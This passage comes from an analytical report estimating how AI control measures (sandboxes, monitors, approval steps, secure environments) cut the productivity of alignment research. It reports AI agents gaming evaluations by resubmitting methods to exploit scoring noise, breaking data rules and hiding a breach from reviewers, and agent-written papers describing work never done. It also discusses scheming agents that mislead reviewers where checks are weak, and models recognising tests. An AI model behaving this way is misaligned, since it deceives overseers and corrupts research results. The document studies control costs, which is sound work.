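The research could have suffered even if every chip had moved straight from Astra to another model. A chip counts the same in these figures whether it runs a team's first-choice experiment or its twentieth. The total also measures the chips assigned to a workload, and a team can be assigned chips without getting much from them.

The loss of output depends on what an hour of computing was worth in each use. Suppose every hour on other models before 7 August was worth one unit of research. The table shows the loss of output for different values of an Astra hour and of the work that replaced it:

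| Value of an Astra hour | Replacement worth 1 per hour | Replacement worth 0.5 | Replacement worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 9% | 15% |
| 2 | 14% | 19% | 24% |

The same 2% fall in computing could therefore accompany a loss of 2% to 24% of output. The loss would be as low as 2% only if the replacement work were as good as the Astra work it displaced, which is unlikely because researchers had chosen to spend those hours on Astra. It would reach 24% only if the replacement work were worthless, which is also unlikely because a large company usually has many reasonable experiments waiting for chips.

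The value of the replacement also depends on what the researchers were using Astra for. If they were using it to write code or propose experiments, a somewhat weaker model could do much of the same work, more slowly or with more mistakes. If they wanted to know whether Astra deceives its users, training another model wouldn't answer the question, although it might help them develop a method to try on Astra later. OpenAI's figures come from reinforcement learning, where researchers are usually studying the model itself, so a low value for some of the replacement work seems plausible.

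Counts of experiments have the same weakness. In August 2026, during the restrictions, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. More computing and better agents probably explain much of the long-run increase. But the measure covers only people who ran experiments, so anyone whose work the restrictions stopped completely would presumably drop out of the average instead of lowering it. OpenAI warns that such counts are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because research has many possible bottlenecks and more activity doesn't mean proportionally faster progress.

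### Migration costs and lasting costs

To predict next year's output, a developer has to separate the temporary disruption of moving to a new environment from the lasting loss of productivity caused by working in it. OpenAI's pauses, its review of each workload and most of the engineering are part of the temporary disruption. For example, a team that has rebuilt its training pipeline for a secure environment doesn't have to keep rebuilding it.

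Other controls impose an ongoing burden. OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for any workload that runs model-written code, and it separates high-risk workloads from the internet. It has removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back standing privileges, which are permissions that a person or program always holds. People who relied on these services or privileges may now have to request access when they need it. OpenAI is also investing in automated tests that continually run simulated attacks against the boundaries. These tests use computing power, as does the monitoring.

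Small delays in starting a sandbox can add up, because a reinforcement learning run may open a new one for each of many thousands of attempts. Suppose each attempt takes 60 seconds and an ordinary container takes two seconds to start. If a more strongly isolated sandbox takes ten seconds, each attempt lasts 70 seconds instead of 62, and the same set-up completes 11% fewer attempts in the same time. An agent that opens one sandbox for a whole 1.5-hour research cycle would lose only about 0.1% of its time. Engineers can often hide the delay by starting the next sandbox before it is needed, so part of a lasting slowdown may shrink with practice.

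OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total for the training they covered. A permanent 5% loss of productivity would take 500 days to add up to the same lost time, and a 10% loss would take 250. The pauses may therefore matter more over a year or less, but the permanent loss probably matters more over several years.

This assumes that the disruption doesn't recur. OpenAI's second pause began about nine weeks after the July shutdown, and between 20 July and the end of September, reinforcement learning on its most advanced models was paused for about a third of the time. If each new model or incident leads to another pause, the developer should count pauses as a recurring loss of time, and 25 days is 7% of a year. Building the secure environment early may prevent some of this. A team that already works in the strictest environment can continue when a new model turns out to need it, whereas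 in August many workloads had to wait until their teams had moved them.

### Approval before each action

A developer can have the agent ask a person for approval each time before it takes a given action, rather than blocking that action in advance. The person can allow an unusual download for a good reason and refuse the next one, but the agent's progress then depends on how quickly the person replies.

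In the example based on the August experiment, five agents take 14,400 actions in 240 agent-hours, or one a minute. If a person takes an average of one minute to approve each action, actions take two minutes on average instead of one, and the agents get half as much done. Even at ten seconds per request, approving everything takes 40 hours of the person's time, and ten seconds is hardly enough to read a command, let alone judge its purpose in an experiment.

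The programmer Simon Willison argues that confirmation fatigue is real and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. Once people tire of the prompts, the prompts still delay the developer's work but provide little checking.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, deal with such requests. By default, the agent asks before each action, but users can let it proceed without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let it do so throughout about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Their higher rate of interruptions, around 9% of turns compared with 5% among new users, suggests that many have swapped approval in advance for watching the work and stepping in. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

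People are also less involved in agents' work on complex tasks. On the interface Anthropic's customers use to build agents, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may also come from more experienced users. Between autumn 2025 and January 2026, Claude Code's longest stretches of working alone (the top 0.1% of turns) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Because this growth was steady and didn't jump with each new model, Anthropic infers that its models could handle more independence than people were giving them, although users may also have been setting more ambitious tasks.

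On this evidence, Anthropic advises against requiring a person to approve every action, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. Anthropic sells the agent, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The data are also a limited guide to alignment research. Nearly all the Claude Code sessions involved software, which people can test before they use it, and Anthropic accepts that the shift away from approvals may be slower where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. The users were also probably watching for mistakes and wasted effort rather than deliberate sabotage. An interruption that comes soon enough to correct a misunderstanding may be too late to stop a hostile action.

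### Fixed boundaries

In Anthropic's August experiment, an agent could read, plan and write code inside its sandbox without asking. It needed approval only once per method, and this came from a monitor rather than a person. Each 1.5-hour cycle involved about 90 actions, so the agent needed around 160 approvals for each fault, compared with 14,400 if every action had required one.

The approval applied only to the exact code that the monitor had read, so the agent had to resubmit the code if it later fixed a bug. A second approval from an automated monitor takes little time. If each approval came from a busy expert, though, this requirement could slow the work, because agents might put off small improvements or save them up.

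A boundary takes work to build, but the amount of work doesn't grow with the number of actions the agents take. Suppose building one takes an engineer 40 hours, and approving every action in a single experiment, at ten seconds each, also takes 40 hours. Over ten such experiments, approvals would take 400 hours, while the boundary would still take 40 plus some maintenance. The boundary would also save the time agents spend waiting for approval, which these figures don't include.

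A boundary can block useful work because somebody has to decide in advance what the research will need. If an engineer leaves out a useful software library, every experiment that needs it fails or has to work around the gap until somebody notices. Missing access is a common problem in ordinary use too. In Anthropic's data, when Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so 12% of the time to request missing credentials or access and another 11% to get approval or confirmation. A developer can reduce the damage by letting agents ask for exceptions and counting the requests. Ten requests for the same library in a week are a good reason to add it, though the count will miss agents that changed their plans instead of asking.

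A developer can also require human approval only for irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents took were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the five agents in the example would make about 115 requests instead of 14,400. If a person spent five minutes reading each one while the agent waited, the agents would lose 4% of their time, and the person would spend less than ten hours on the requests instead of 40. Research agents in a closed sandbox may take even fewer irreversible actions, because they mostly edit files and train small models that a developer can delete.

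## Which alignment research loses most, and when checks raise output

How much a control measure reduces the productivity of alignment research depends on what access the research needs and on how hard it is to tell whether the result is right. For example, denying an agent access to model weights would stop it from looking for where a model represents a lie, but would not affect a project that compares arguments from published papers.

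### Four kinds of work

| Kind of research | Access it needs | How somebody tells whether it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Improving scores on safety benchmarks | A model that has the fault, often a small public one | A program scores the trained model |
| Studying a model's internals | Weights and internal activity | Further experiments, then judgement about what they mean |
| Building deliberately flawed models | Harmful training data and permission to produce bad behaviour | Tests for the fault, then judgement about how realistic it is |
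| Conceptual research | Little beyond papers | An expert thinks the argument through |

Benchmark work is the easiest to do under restrictions. Anthropic's August agents did their main search on small public models, which a developer can put in a closed sandbox along with the training data. The productivity loss is large mainly when a rule forbids the technique that works, or when the team wants to try its method on the company's own newest model.

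Research on a model's internals is harder to restrict without stopping it. A researcher might find a pattern of activity that appears whenever a model gives in to a user's false belief, then suppress the pattern and see whether the model gives in less. Like activation steering, this requires access to the model's internals. Researchers can do much of this work on public models, but to find out whether the newest model has the same pattern, they need its weights, which companies guard closely. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra lists stricter isolation and the encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) among its precautions.

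Even human researchers may need a formal agreement to get this access. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. Another, Apollo Research, will get training checkpoints and training data, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. Removing this information protects OpenAI's secrets and isn't a response to distrust of agents, but it reduces useful output in the same way, because other researchers can't easily build on a result without seeing the evidence.

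Research on deliberately flawed models probably has the largest share of wrongly blocked work. Researchers build these models so that they know the right answer when they test a method. For example, they can train a model to deceive and check whether a lie detector catches it. A monitor that looks for deception will probably flag the training data, the model's answers and the agent's notes. The developer can exempt the project, but then real misbehaviour by the agent would be hard to tell from the misbehaviour that researchers trained into the model.

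Conceptual research addresses questions such as whether a model's good behaviour in tests is evidence that it will behave well when it has real power. Its productivity losses come from review, since closed networks and locked weights barely slow it.

### Why a score is cheaper to check than an argument

In an essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. They judge "number-go-up" work by whether a metric improved, and "normal science" by whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new predictions it makes. They can't rely mainly on experiments or proofs to judge conceptual research, so they have to think it through. Carlsmith counts much of alignment research as normal science and calls this part empirical alignment research. He is fairly optimistic about automating it because people have a good record of judging such work,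 much better than their record in philosophy and futurism.

Scoring a new method takes little human effort because the difficult thinking only has to be done once. In the August experiment, people chose and validated the benchmarks, and each new method then needed only machine time to score. Arguments have no reusable test because each has its own premises, and a reviewer has to find the weak one.

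Suppose an agent writes one argument an hour, and an expert needs four hours to check each. In a 40-hour week, the agent writes 40 arguments and the expert checks ten. A control measure that halved the agent's speed would not reduce the number of checked arguments, since the agent would still write 20 a week. But Carlsmith points out that reviewers need higher standards if the agent may be scheming, that is, hiding its aims and working against its developers. If those standards raise the checking time per argument from four hours to six, the expert checks fewer than seven a week, and output falls by a third.

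Trusting an agent that has done well on scored tasks is a reasonable way to save that time only if the agent is honest. A scheming agent could do good work where checks are strong and mislead people where they are weak. Carlsmith's preferred solution is to use automated empirical research to improve the methods for checking everything else. If he is right, restrictions that slow empirical work today also delay help for the people who review arguments.

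Scoring also takes some human judgement. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single benchmark, the resulting method didn't generalise. People therefore have to choose a set of tests that together capture the fault. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI found that models which often reason about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, contrary to what one might expect. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the test was more useful for ranking models than for predicting how often one would misbehave.

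Experts often disagree about finished research even when it includes experiments. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). A developer who asks one reviewer for a quick verdict on an agent's paper shouldn't expect a more reliable answer.

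### The shadow evaluations

The Princeton-led test used the questions of two unpublished papers. Kirgis and colleagues designed this method, which they call a shadow evaluation, as an alternative to benchmarks and ordinary conference reviews. The agent can't look up the findings, and its answers are graded by the papers' authors, who have already spent months on the questions.

Both papers were NeurIPS 2026 submissions. One, by a group that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when new data falls outside what a model for tabular data can handle. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each for six days, with $3,000 for model use, additional compute credits, and full web access.

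On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections. The graders objected to hand-picked or artificial data, conclusions that went beyond the evidence, and nearly unreadable writing. The agents' first ideas resembled the authors' own, but the agents abandoned them far too soon. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other discarded six approaches within 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that nothing would work.

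The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty chip servers and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. They also produced a few minor findings that interested the authors. Researchers already knew, for example, that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. One agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

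The sample was tiny, the grading was not blind, and the graders may have preferred their own approach. Some of the team's leaders are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Kirgis and colleagues disclose this and released the full reviews. They also repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same failures, so a quirk of one model or its software is a less likely explanation.

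Newer models don't seem to have solved the problem. Inc. Russia describes a test by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in which nine systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each worked on 15 open problems in the physical sciences and computing. None of the 135 papers met all the requirements set by the experts who supplied the problems. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, also concludes that it can't, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

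If agents working alone produce almost no good answers to open questions, control measures can't reduce that number by much. R is also nearly impossible to measure here, because it would be a ratio of two numbers close to zero.

Agents evidently can't lead open-ended research, but they still speed it up a good deal when people direct it, and control measures put that help at risk. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's safety and post-training researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind the company's two Astra models, although the models helped to carry them out. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3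 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

The shadow evaluations also suggest that the effect of monitoring on output depends on how much of its budget an agent uses. Both Opus agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so they could easily have covered monitoring that added 20% to the cost. GPT-5.6 Sol used up the same budget in just over two days and had little left for its larger experiments, so it would have run fewer tests with the same monitoring.

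Review would have been expensive in either case. Kirgis and colleagues say that grading at this depth takes experts days. Two eight-hour days at $150 an hour would cost $2,400, about twice the cost of model use for either Opus agent.

### Does control hurt alignment more than capability research?

Carlsmith notes that capability research includes a lot of "number-go-up" work, which aims to improve a measurable result. A team that wants faster training can measure speed, and it can often develop the technique on an older model. But an alignment team that wants to know whether the newest model deceives people has to study that model. Chen and colleagues add that some faults have no benchmark because they are new in the most advanced models or seemed too minor to measure in weaker ones. The research most likely to find such faults requires the most restricted models and often involves having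 them do dangerous things.

The restrictions of summer 2026, however, fell heavily on capability work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models and held back its largest planned run. Much alignment research can proceed on small public models, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads to its new secure environments first. Carlsmith observes that the difficulty of evaluating some research will slow the automation of capability work too, so companies have commercial reasons to find better ways of checking it.

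Moving safety workloads first can save the safety team a lot of time. Suppose a company has 60 workloads to move, 20 of them for safety, and can move ten a week. In random order, each waits 3.5 weeks on average. If the safety workloads go first, they wait 1.5 weeks on average and the others wait 4.5. The priority stops helping once everything has moved. The safety team then works behind the same closed network as everybody else, and its agents may still lack access to the weights they need.

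Control measures therefore probably hurt alignment research less during a move and more afterwards, at least for projects on the newest models. OpenAI hasn't published research output for the two areas separately, so nobody outside the company can check this.

The difference matters even if both kinds of research are speeding up. If agents would double the speed of each, but control measures cut capability output by 10% and alignment output by 30%, capability research would run at 1.8 times its old speed and alignment research at 1.4 times, so alignment would still fall behind.

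### More workweeks are not more results

Documented workweeks on safety and alignment at OpenAI rose 77% from January to September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. OpenAI attributes the rise to new hires and to researchers who moved from other work, and says growth picked up significantly after its response to the July security incident. This is good evidence that the company assigned more people to the work, but much weaker evidence that the control measures did little harm.

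Workweeks are an input. If output per workweek fell by 43%, a 77% rise in workweeks would only just make up for it, because 1.77 × 0.57 is about 1. The hiring could therefore completely hide a loss close to the 44% in the example based on Anthropic's August runs.

Control measures can cause part of the rise. If a person now spends two days preparing a dataset that an agent used to prepare in an afternoon, recorded human effort on alignment rises without any more research getting done. Time spent on the incident or on rebuilding experiments for a secure environment may also count as safety work, though OpenAI doesn't give a breakdown. New staff need time to learn, and colleagues have to teach them.

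Some of the extra effort has surely produced useful research, since more people can pursue more ideas. To find out how much, OpenAI would have to count results that other researchers later used, such as a training method that went into a released model.

### When a check adds output

In the August experiment, Chen and colleagues scanned the records of all 1,601 methods after the runs and excluded the 39 (2.4%) that involved cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score from noise in the scoring. In most of the others, it had broken the rules on training data or hidden a breach from the reviewer.

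Resubmission can do hidden damage by misleading other agents. Suppose a method's true score is 23% and repeated measurements have a standard deviation of two percentage points. The best of ten measurements will average about 26%. The other agents see a three-point improvement, look for its cause and start to copy details that had no effect.

A completely false result does more harm. In the example based on the August runs, five agents make a total of 160 attempts at 1.5 hours each. Suppose that in one run out of five, a bug lets test questions into the training data after the first 40 attempts. The affected method goes to the top of the leaderboard, and half of the remaining 120 attempts build on it and are wasted. That run loses 60 attempts, an average of 12 per run across all runs.

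Now suppose a reviewer checks each method that takes the lead before the others can copy it. If 12 methods take the lead during a run and each check holds up one agent for half an hour, the team loses six agent-hours, or four attempts. The table assumes that the reviewer always finds the bug:

| Procedure | Attempts made | Attempts misled, on average | Useful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 160 | 12 | 148 |
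| Check each new leader | 156 | 0 | 156 |
| Check every method | 120 | 0 | 120 |

Checking the leaders raises useful output by 5%. If each check takes 15 minutes, this requires three hours of the reviewer's time, which costs $450. Checking everything finds the same bug but reduces output by 19%, because most of the delay comes from checking methods that nobody was going to copy.

Checking the leaders saves at least as much work as it takes if a false leader appears in at least one run out of 15. In August, only one of the 39 cheating attempts reached the top three for its fault, and it was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked. Excluding the cheats therefore changed the final results very little. But a monitor had already approved every method's code before training, and the agents might have produced more false leaders without it.

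False results seem to be much more common when agents write whole papers. In the Carnegie Mellon test, about 114 of the 135 papers failed an integrity check, mostly because they described work the agents had not done. Some also gave figures that contradicted the agents' own logs. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also a contestant and had the most papers without violations, 11 out of 15, so the ranking may be biased. Human scientists agreed with its assessments of scientific quality about two-thirds of the time. Even if the judge was too strict, a team that trusted all 135 papers would have wasted much of its later work.

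A check helps only if someone acts on what it finds. In the shadow evaluations, the agent coordinating each project was told to double-check its helpers' work. It caught all five results that the helpers had invented or misreported, so none reached the final papers. The agents also asked AI reviewers to comment on their drafts, and the reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. But the reviewers listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. After fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own review tool had still not accepted a draft.

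### Which checks belong to the cost of control

A developer can decide whether to count a check as a cost of control by asking whether it would keep the check if it knew that the agent was honest but made mistakes.

By that test, most of the checks in the August experiment were ordinary scientific practice. The benchmark was hidden, and agents wrote their papers before they had results, which kept them from making up a justification afterwards. A monitor compared each paper with the code and rejected any method that left out a detail needed to repeat it. Human researchers need such precautions too, since some also repeat an experiment until the number looks good.

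Other measures make sense mainly because the agent may be hostile. Without that risk, a developer wouldn't replace a capable reviewer with a weaker trusted model, stop a harmless experiment because nobody could explain an alert within 30 minutes, or pay an expert to look for sabotage in code that already works.

Many reviews look for both honest mistakes and hidden ones, and only the extra time spent looking for hidden ones counts as a cost of control. Suppose a reviewer spends ten minutes per method looking for honest mistakes and five looking for hidden ones. Reviewing all 160 methods costs $6,000, of which $2,000 is the cost of control.

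The same distinction changes R. A good team would check its leading methods anyway, so the baseline in the example should be 156 useful attempts, the output with those checks, rather than 148, the output with none. If distrust makes the team check every method, output falls to 120 and R is 0.77. Using 148 as the baseline would give an R of 0.81 and understate the productivity lost to control.

Distrust can also produce benefits that do belong in the calculation. A reviewer looking for sabotage may find an unintentional bug that an ordinary review would have missed. If that saves ten attempts in the example, the team has 130 useful attempts and R rises to 0.83.

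## How to measure the cost

A team can't work both with and without control measures at the same time. To estimate R, a developer has to decide what counts as output, then find a fair substitute for the condition it didn't observe.

### What to count

The outputs that are easiest to count usually reveal the least about progress:

| Output | Effort to collect | Link to progress |
|---|---|---|
| Code written | Almost none | Very weak, since the code may be unnecessary or wrong |
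| Experiments run | Almost none | Weak, since many experiments answer nothing |
| Tasks completed | Somebody has to judge each task | Moderate, if the tasks were worth doing |
| Valid findings | Somebody has to review or repeat the work | Strong |
| Findings later used | Months or years of tracking | Strongest |

Anthropic reported that its Mythos model led its staff to merge eight times as much code, but METR (2026) warns that the amount of code is hard to translate into research productivity. A control measure can even increase the amount of code written. If a reviewer rejects a script and the agent rewrites it, the agent has written twice as much code for one experiment. Spending on agents is no better a measure, because it is an input. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September.

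Completed tasks are more informative, but somebody has to decide which ones succeeded. OpenAI uses an AI classifier for this and leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. Such tasks are probably most common in open-ended research, so a comparison that excludes them could miss much of the work that is hardest to judge.

A finding is valid if the conclusion follows from the data and a second team gets the same result when it repeats the experiment. Repeating every experiment would roughly double the work, but a team can repeat a random tenth of them. The best evidence that a finding is valuable is that other researchers later use it, but this evidence comes too late for most decisions about controls, and some findings spread mainly because the researchers behind them are well known. A practical compromise is to compare control measures now by the number of valid findings produced under each,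 and to check a year later how many of those findings other researchers have used.

### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, about what they gained from AI tools. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast. METR also asked three differently worded questions about the value of their work, and the median answers were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times.

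The gap exists partly because people change what they work on. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard, which would have taken much longer by hand but isn't very important to the project. Suppose agents let a researcher finish a ten-hour analysis in five hours and a 30-hour dashboard in three. The researcher has done 40 hours' worth of work in eight, a fivefold gain in speed. If the dashboard is only as useful as six more hours of analysis, the work is worth 16 hours of analysis, a twofold gain in value.

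Now suppose a new rule forbids the dashboard, and the researcher spends all eight hours on analysis, still at twice the manual speed. Measured by speed, output falls from 40 hours' worth to 16, a loss of 60%, but its value does not fall. Measuring speed can also understate the loss, because it leaves out valuable work that would be impossible without AI. R should therefore compare value.

Value is harder for people to estimate. Respondents should have given roughly equivalent answers to two of METR's questions but didn't. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could see public work from two of these seven and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about its earlier findings on such overestimates, reported the smallest gains of any group.

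### Random assignment

A developer can assign tasks at random to lighter or heavier controls. With enough tasks, the two groups should differ little apart from the controls, so the controls are the likely cause of any clear difference in output.

METR used this design in 2025 to test AI tools, as IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* describes. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their normal work, and METR randomly chose the ones on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to speed them up by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had sped them up by 20%. The tools were much weaker than today's, so the measured slowdown is out of date. But the developers' misjudgment is still a good reason not to rely on researchers' own estimates of how much a control measure reduces their productivity.

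Writing the list in advance would also help in a trial of control measures. A researcher who doesn't yet know which controls will apply will include projects that the controls might discourage, and those running the trial can record which of these the researcher later drops. This captures some of the loss that ordinary records miss.

A trial that allows only one task at a time would exaggerate the productivity lost to waiting for approval, because people and agents would have nothing else to do while they waited. People in METR's trial worked on one task at a time, but by mid-October 2026 more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

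A small trial can also make the cost look too low, because waits for review grow steeply as reviewers get busier. The trial should therefore give reviewers enough other work to keep them as busy as they would be under the full policy.

### Staged introduction across teams

If a control measure has to cover a whole team, a developer can introduce it to a few teams at a time, in random order, and compare the teams that have it with those still waiting. Suppose every team produces ten valid findings a month. After the first teams switch, they produce eight each, while the others rise to 11 because a better model has come out. Comparing the switched teams with their own past suggests a 20% loss. Comparing them with the waiting teams suggests 27%, which is closer to the truth because the better model would have helped the switched teams too.

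This design captures the effects of crowded queues and shared rules better than random assignment of tasks does. Its main weakness is the small number of teams. If monthly output varies between teams by 30% of the average, a comparison of six teams with six others has a standard error of about 17 percentage points, so a 20% loss in any one month could easily be due to chance. Collecting data over many months helps, and also separates the disruption of the move from the lasting loss of output.

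Teams still waiting for the new rules may not be a fair comparison. If the rules leave chips idle, the developer will probably lend them to those teams, which then produce more than they normally would. This makes the productivity loss look larger than it is for the developer as a whole. The developer can prevent this by keeping each team's staff and computing power fixed during the rollout.

### Before and after

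A developer that tightens controls in an emergency can't wait for a staged rollout, and may only be able to compare output before and after, as with OpenAI's computing figures from summer 2026. Such comparisons are easy to make, but anything else that changed at the same time can distort them.

A simple before-and-after comparison is unlikely to identify a 20% loss from a new safeguard, because even a doubling in pace can be hard to explain with detailed access to a company's data. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused it. But Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists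 Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR also acknowledges that progress may have been unusually slow before the acceleration began.

### The US rules on dangerous pathogens

Biology offers a measured case of security rules that made research more expensive. After the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001, the United States passed laws that restricted who could possess certain dangerous pathogens. Laboratories had to register, and their staff had to pass security checks. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, compared research papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002. For comparison, they also counted papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules didn't cover. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen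 Security*, gives their results as papers per million dollars of research funding:

| Organism | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not covered) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Output per dollar fell to 18% of its earlier level in anthrax research and 43% in Ebola research. It also fell to 65% in *Klebsiella* research, which faced no new rules, so part of the decline probably had other causes. Dividing by 0.65 to adjust for them raises the figures to 27% for anthrax and 66% for Ebola, which reduces the estimated loss for Ebola from 57% to 34%.

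Accounts of the comparison group conflict. Discover's *Study*, quoting *Scientific American*, reported that the figures for the comparison organism stayed the same, in which case no correction is needed. Morse's account is probably better because it gives actual numbers.

Morse, who worked on the first version of the rules at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, argues that the rules can't explain the whole rise in cost. The study didn't account for the kind of research being done, the rising price of laboratory animals, or the expense of animal experiments in high-security laboratories. Universities had also begun to charge more of their scientists' salaries to research grants. Funding for research on the two pathogens also grew after 2001, and some of the new money may have gone into buildings and training that produced papers only later or not at all.

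Interviews with scientists make it likely that the rules caused some of the loss. Elizabeth Casman, one of the study's researchers, says in Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that some scientists reported paperwork had doubled the time their work took. Research money was going to cameras, guards and walls. In 1998, the army virologist Lisa Hensley got clearance for the highest-security laboratory in about a month, but by 2010 a newcomer needed six to nine months to get into a laboratory one level lower. Morse reports that more than one prominent scientist publicly gave up work on the regulated pathogens, and Dias and colleagues found that author turnover was higher in research on those pathogens than in *Klebsiella* research.

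Yet the total number of papers on the two pathogens rose, because funding grew more than enough to offset the loss of efficiency. OpenAI's growing alignment staff could likewise hide a fall in R. A large loss of efficiency also doesn't prove that rules are a mistake. In a later survey cited by Morse, 93.4% of responding investigators agreed that these pathogens should be regulated.

### Logs of waiting, blocked and repeated work

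Logs can supply the values for delay and blocked work in the formula for R if each entry records how long the agent waited, why it waited, whether it had other useful work, and whether its chips were idle.

Suppose a team's agents wait for 100 hours in a week, 60 for instructions and 40 for security approval. During 30 of those 40 hours, they work on something else. The team loses ten agent-hours to the approvals, plus any difference in value between the work the agents did and the work they would have preferred. If its log recorded only total waiting time, the team would estimate the loss at 100 agent-hours.

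To measure blocked work, the developer can have experts review a random sample of refused requests. If they judge 15 out of 20 to be harmless and useful, the best estimate is that 150 out of 200 refused requests were too, with a plausible range of about 100 to 180. To measure repeated work, the developer needs to label each rerun by whether a monitor's rejection or an ordinary bug caused it, since the agent would have had to fix the bug even without the monitor.

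Logs don't record the projects that nobody starts, or the better methods that agents avoid, because of control measures. Requests for help can hint at such problems. OpenAI noticed that posts to one of its main internal technical support channels fell during 2026, as agents took over troubleshooting. If posts to a channel like this jumped after a new security rule, that would suggest the rule was causing trouble, but it wouldn't show how much research was lost.

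### Estimates from transcripts

In February 2026, METR tried a cheaper way to estimate how much AI helps. It collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. A model used a summary of each transcript and the code changes to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts without AI. METR then divided this estimate by the time the staff had spent, counting every ten-minute period in which a person typed at least one message. The estimated time savings factor ranged from about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

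To check the model's time estimates, METR compared them with 34 human ones. Four staff members estimated times for 26 of their own transcripts, and another estimated times for eight pieces of work from the task descriptions and resulting code changes. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones, and most were longer. The correlation between the logarithms of the two sets of estimates was 0.83.

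METR treats the time saving as a soft upper bound on the real gain in productivity, because the model tends to overestimate and because staff used AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In the sample of eight, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time.

A developer could use the same method to compare control measures, by having one model estimate how much successful work is in the transcripts from each level of control. If the model overestimates everything by half, the error cancels out when the developer divides one total by the other. It doesn't cancel if the controls change the transcripts. For example, an agent under heavier controls may write long explanations for its reviewers, and the model could mistake these for extra output.

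If random error typically makes an estimate wrong by a factor of 2.5, a developer needs about 265 tasks at each level of control to reliably detect a 20% loss of productivity, even if the tasks don't differ in any other way. A large company has enough transcripts for that, but it still needs random assignment or another fair basis for comparison, because otherwise the tasks under heavier controls may be more dangerous and difficult.

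### Asking researchers what they would give up

In OpenAI's survey, the median answers valued three months with coding agents at 30% of a team's compute or 40% of its headcount. METR asked respondents how much of their own pay they would give up to keep AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of that month's salary. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the employer gets most of the benefit when a worker is more productive. OpenAI avoided that problem by asking about the team's resources.

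A developer could ask the same kind of question about a safeguard. Suppose a person currently approves every training run. The survey could ask researchers to imagine an automated check doing this for the next three months, inside the same closed environment, and to name the largest share of the team's computing they would give up for the change. If the answer is 6%, the team expects to produce as much as it does now with the automated check and 94% of its computing. If output is proportional to computing, R for the human approval step is 0.94 relative to the automated check. If output grows with the square root of computing, R is 0.97.

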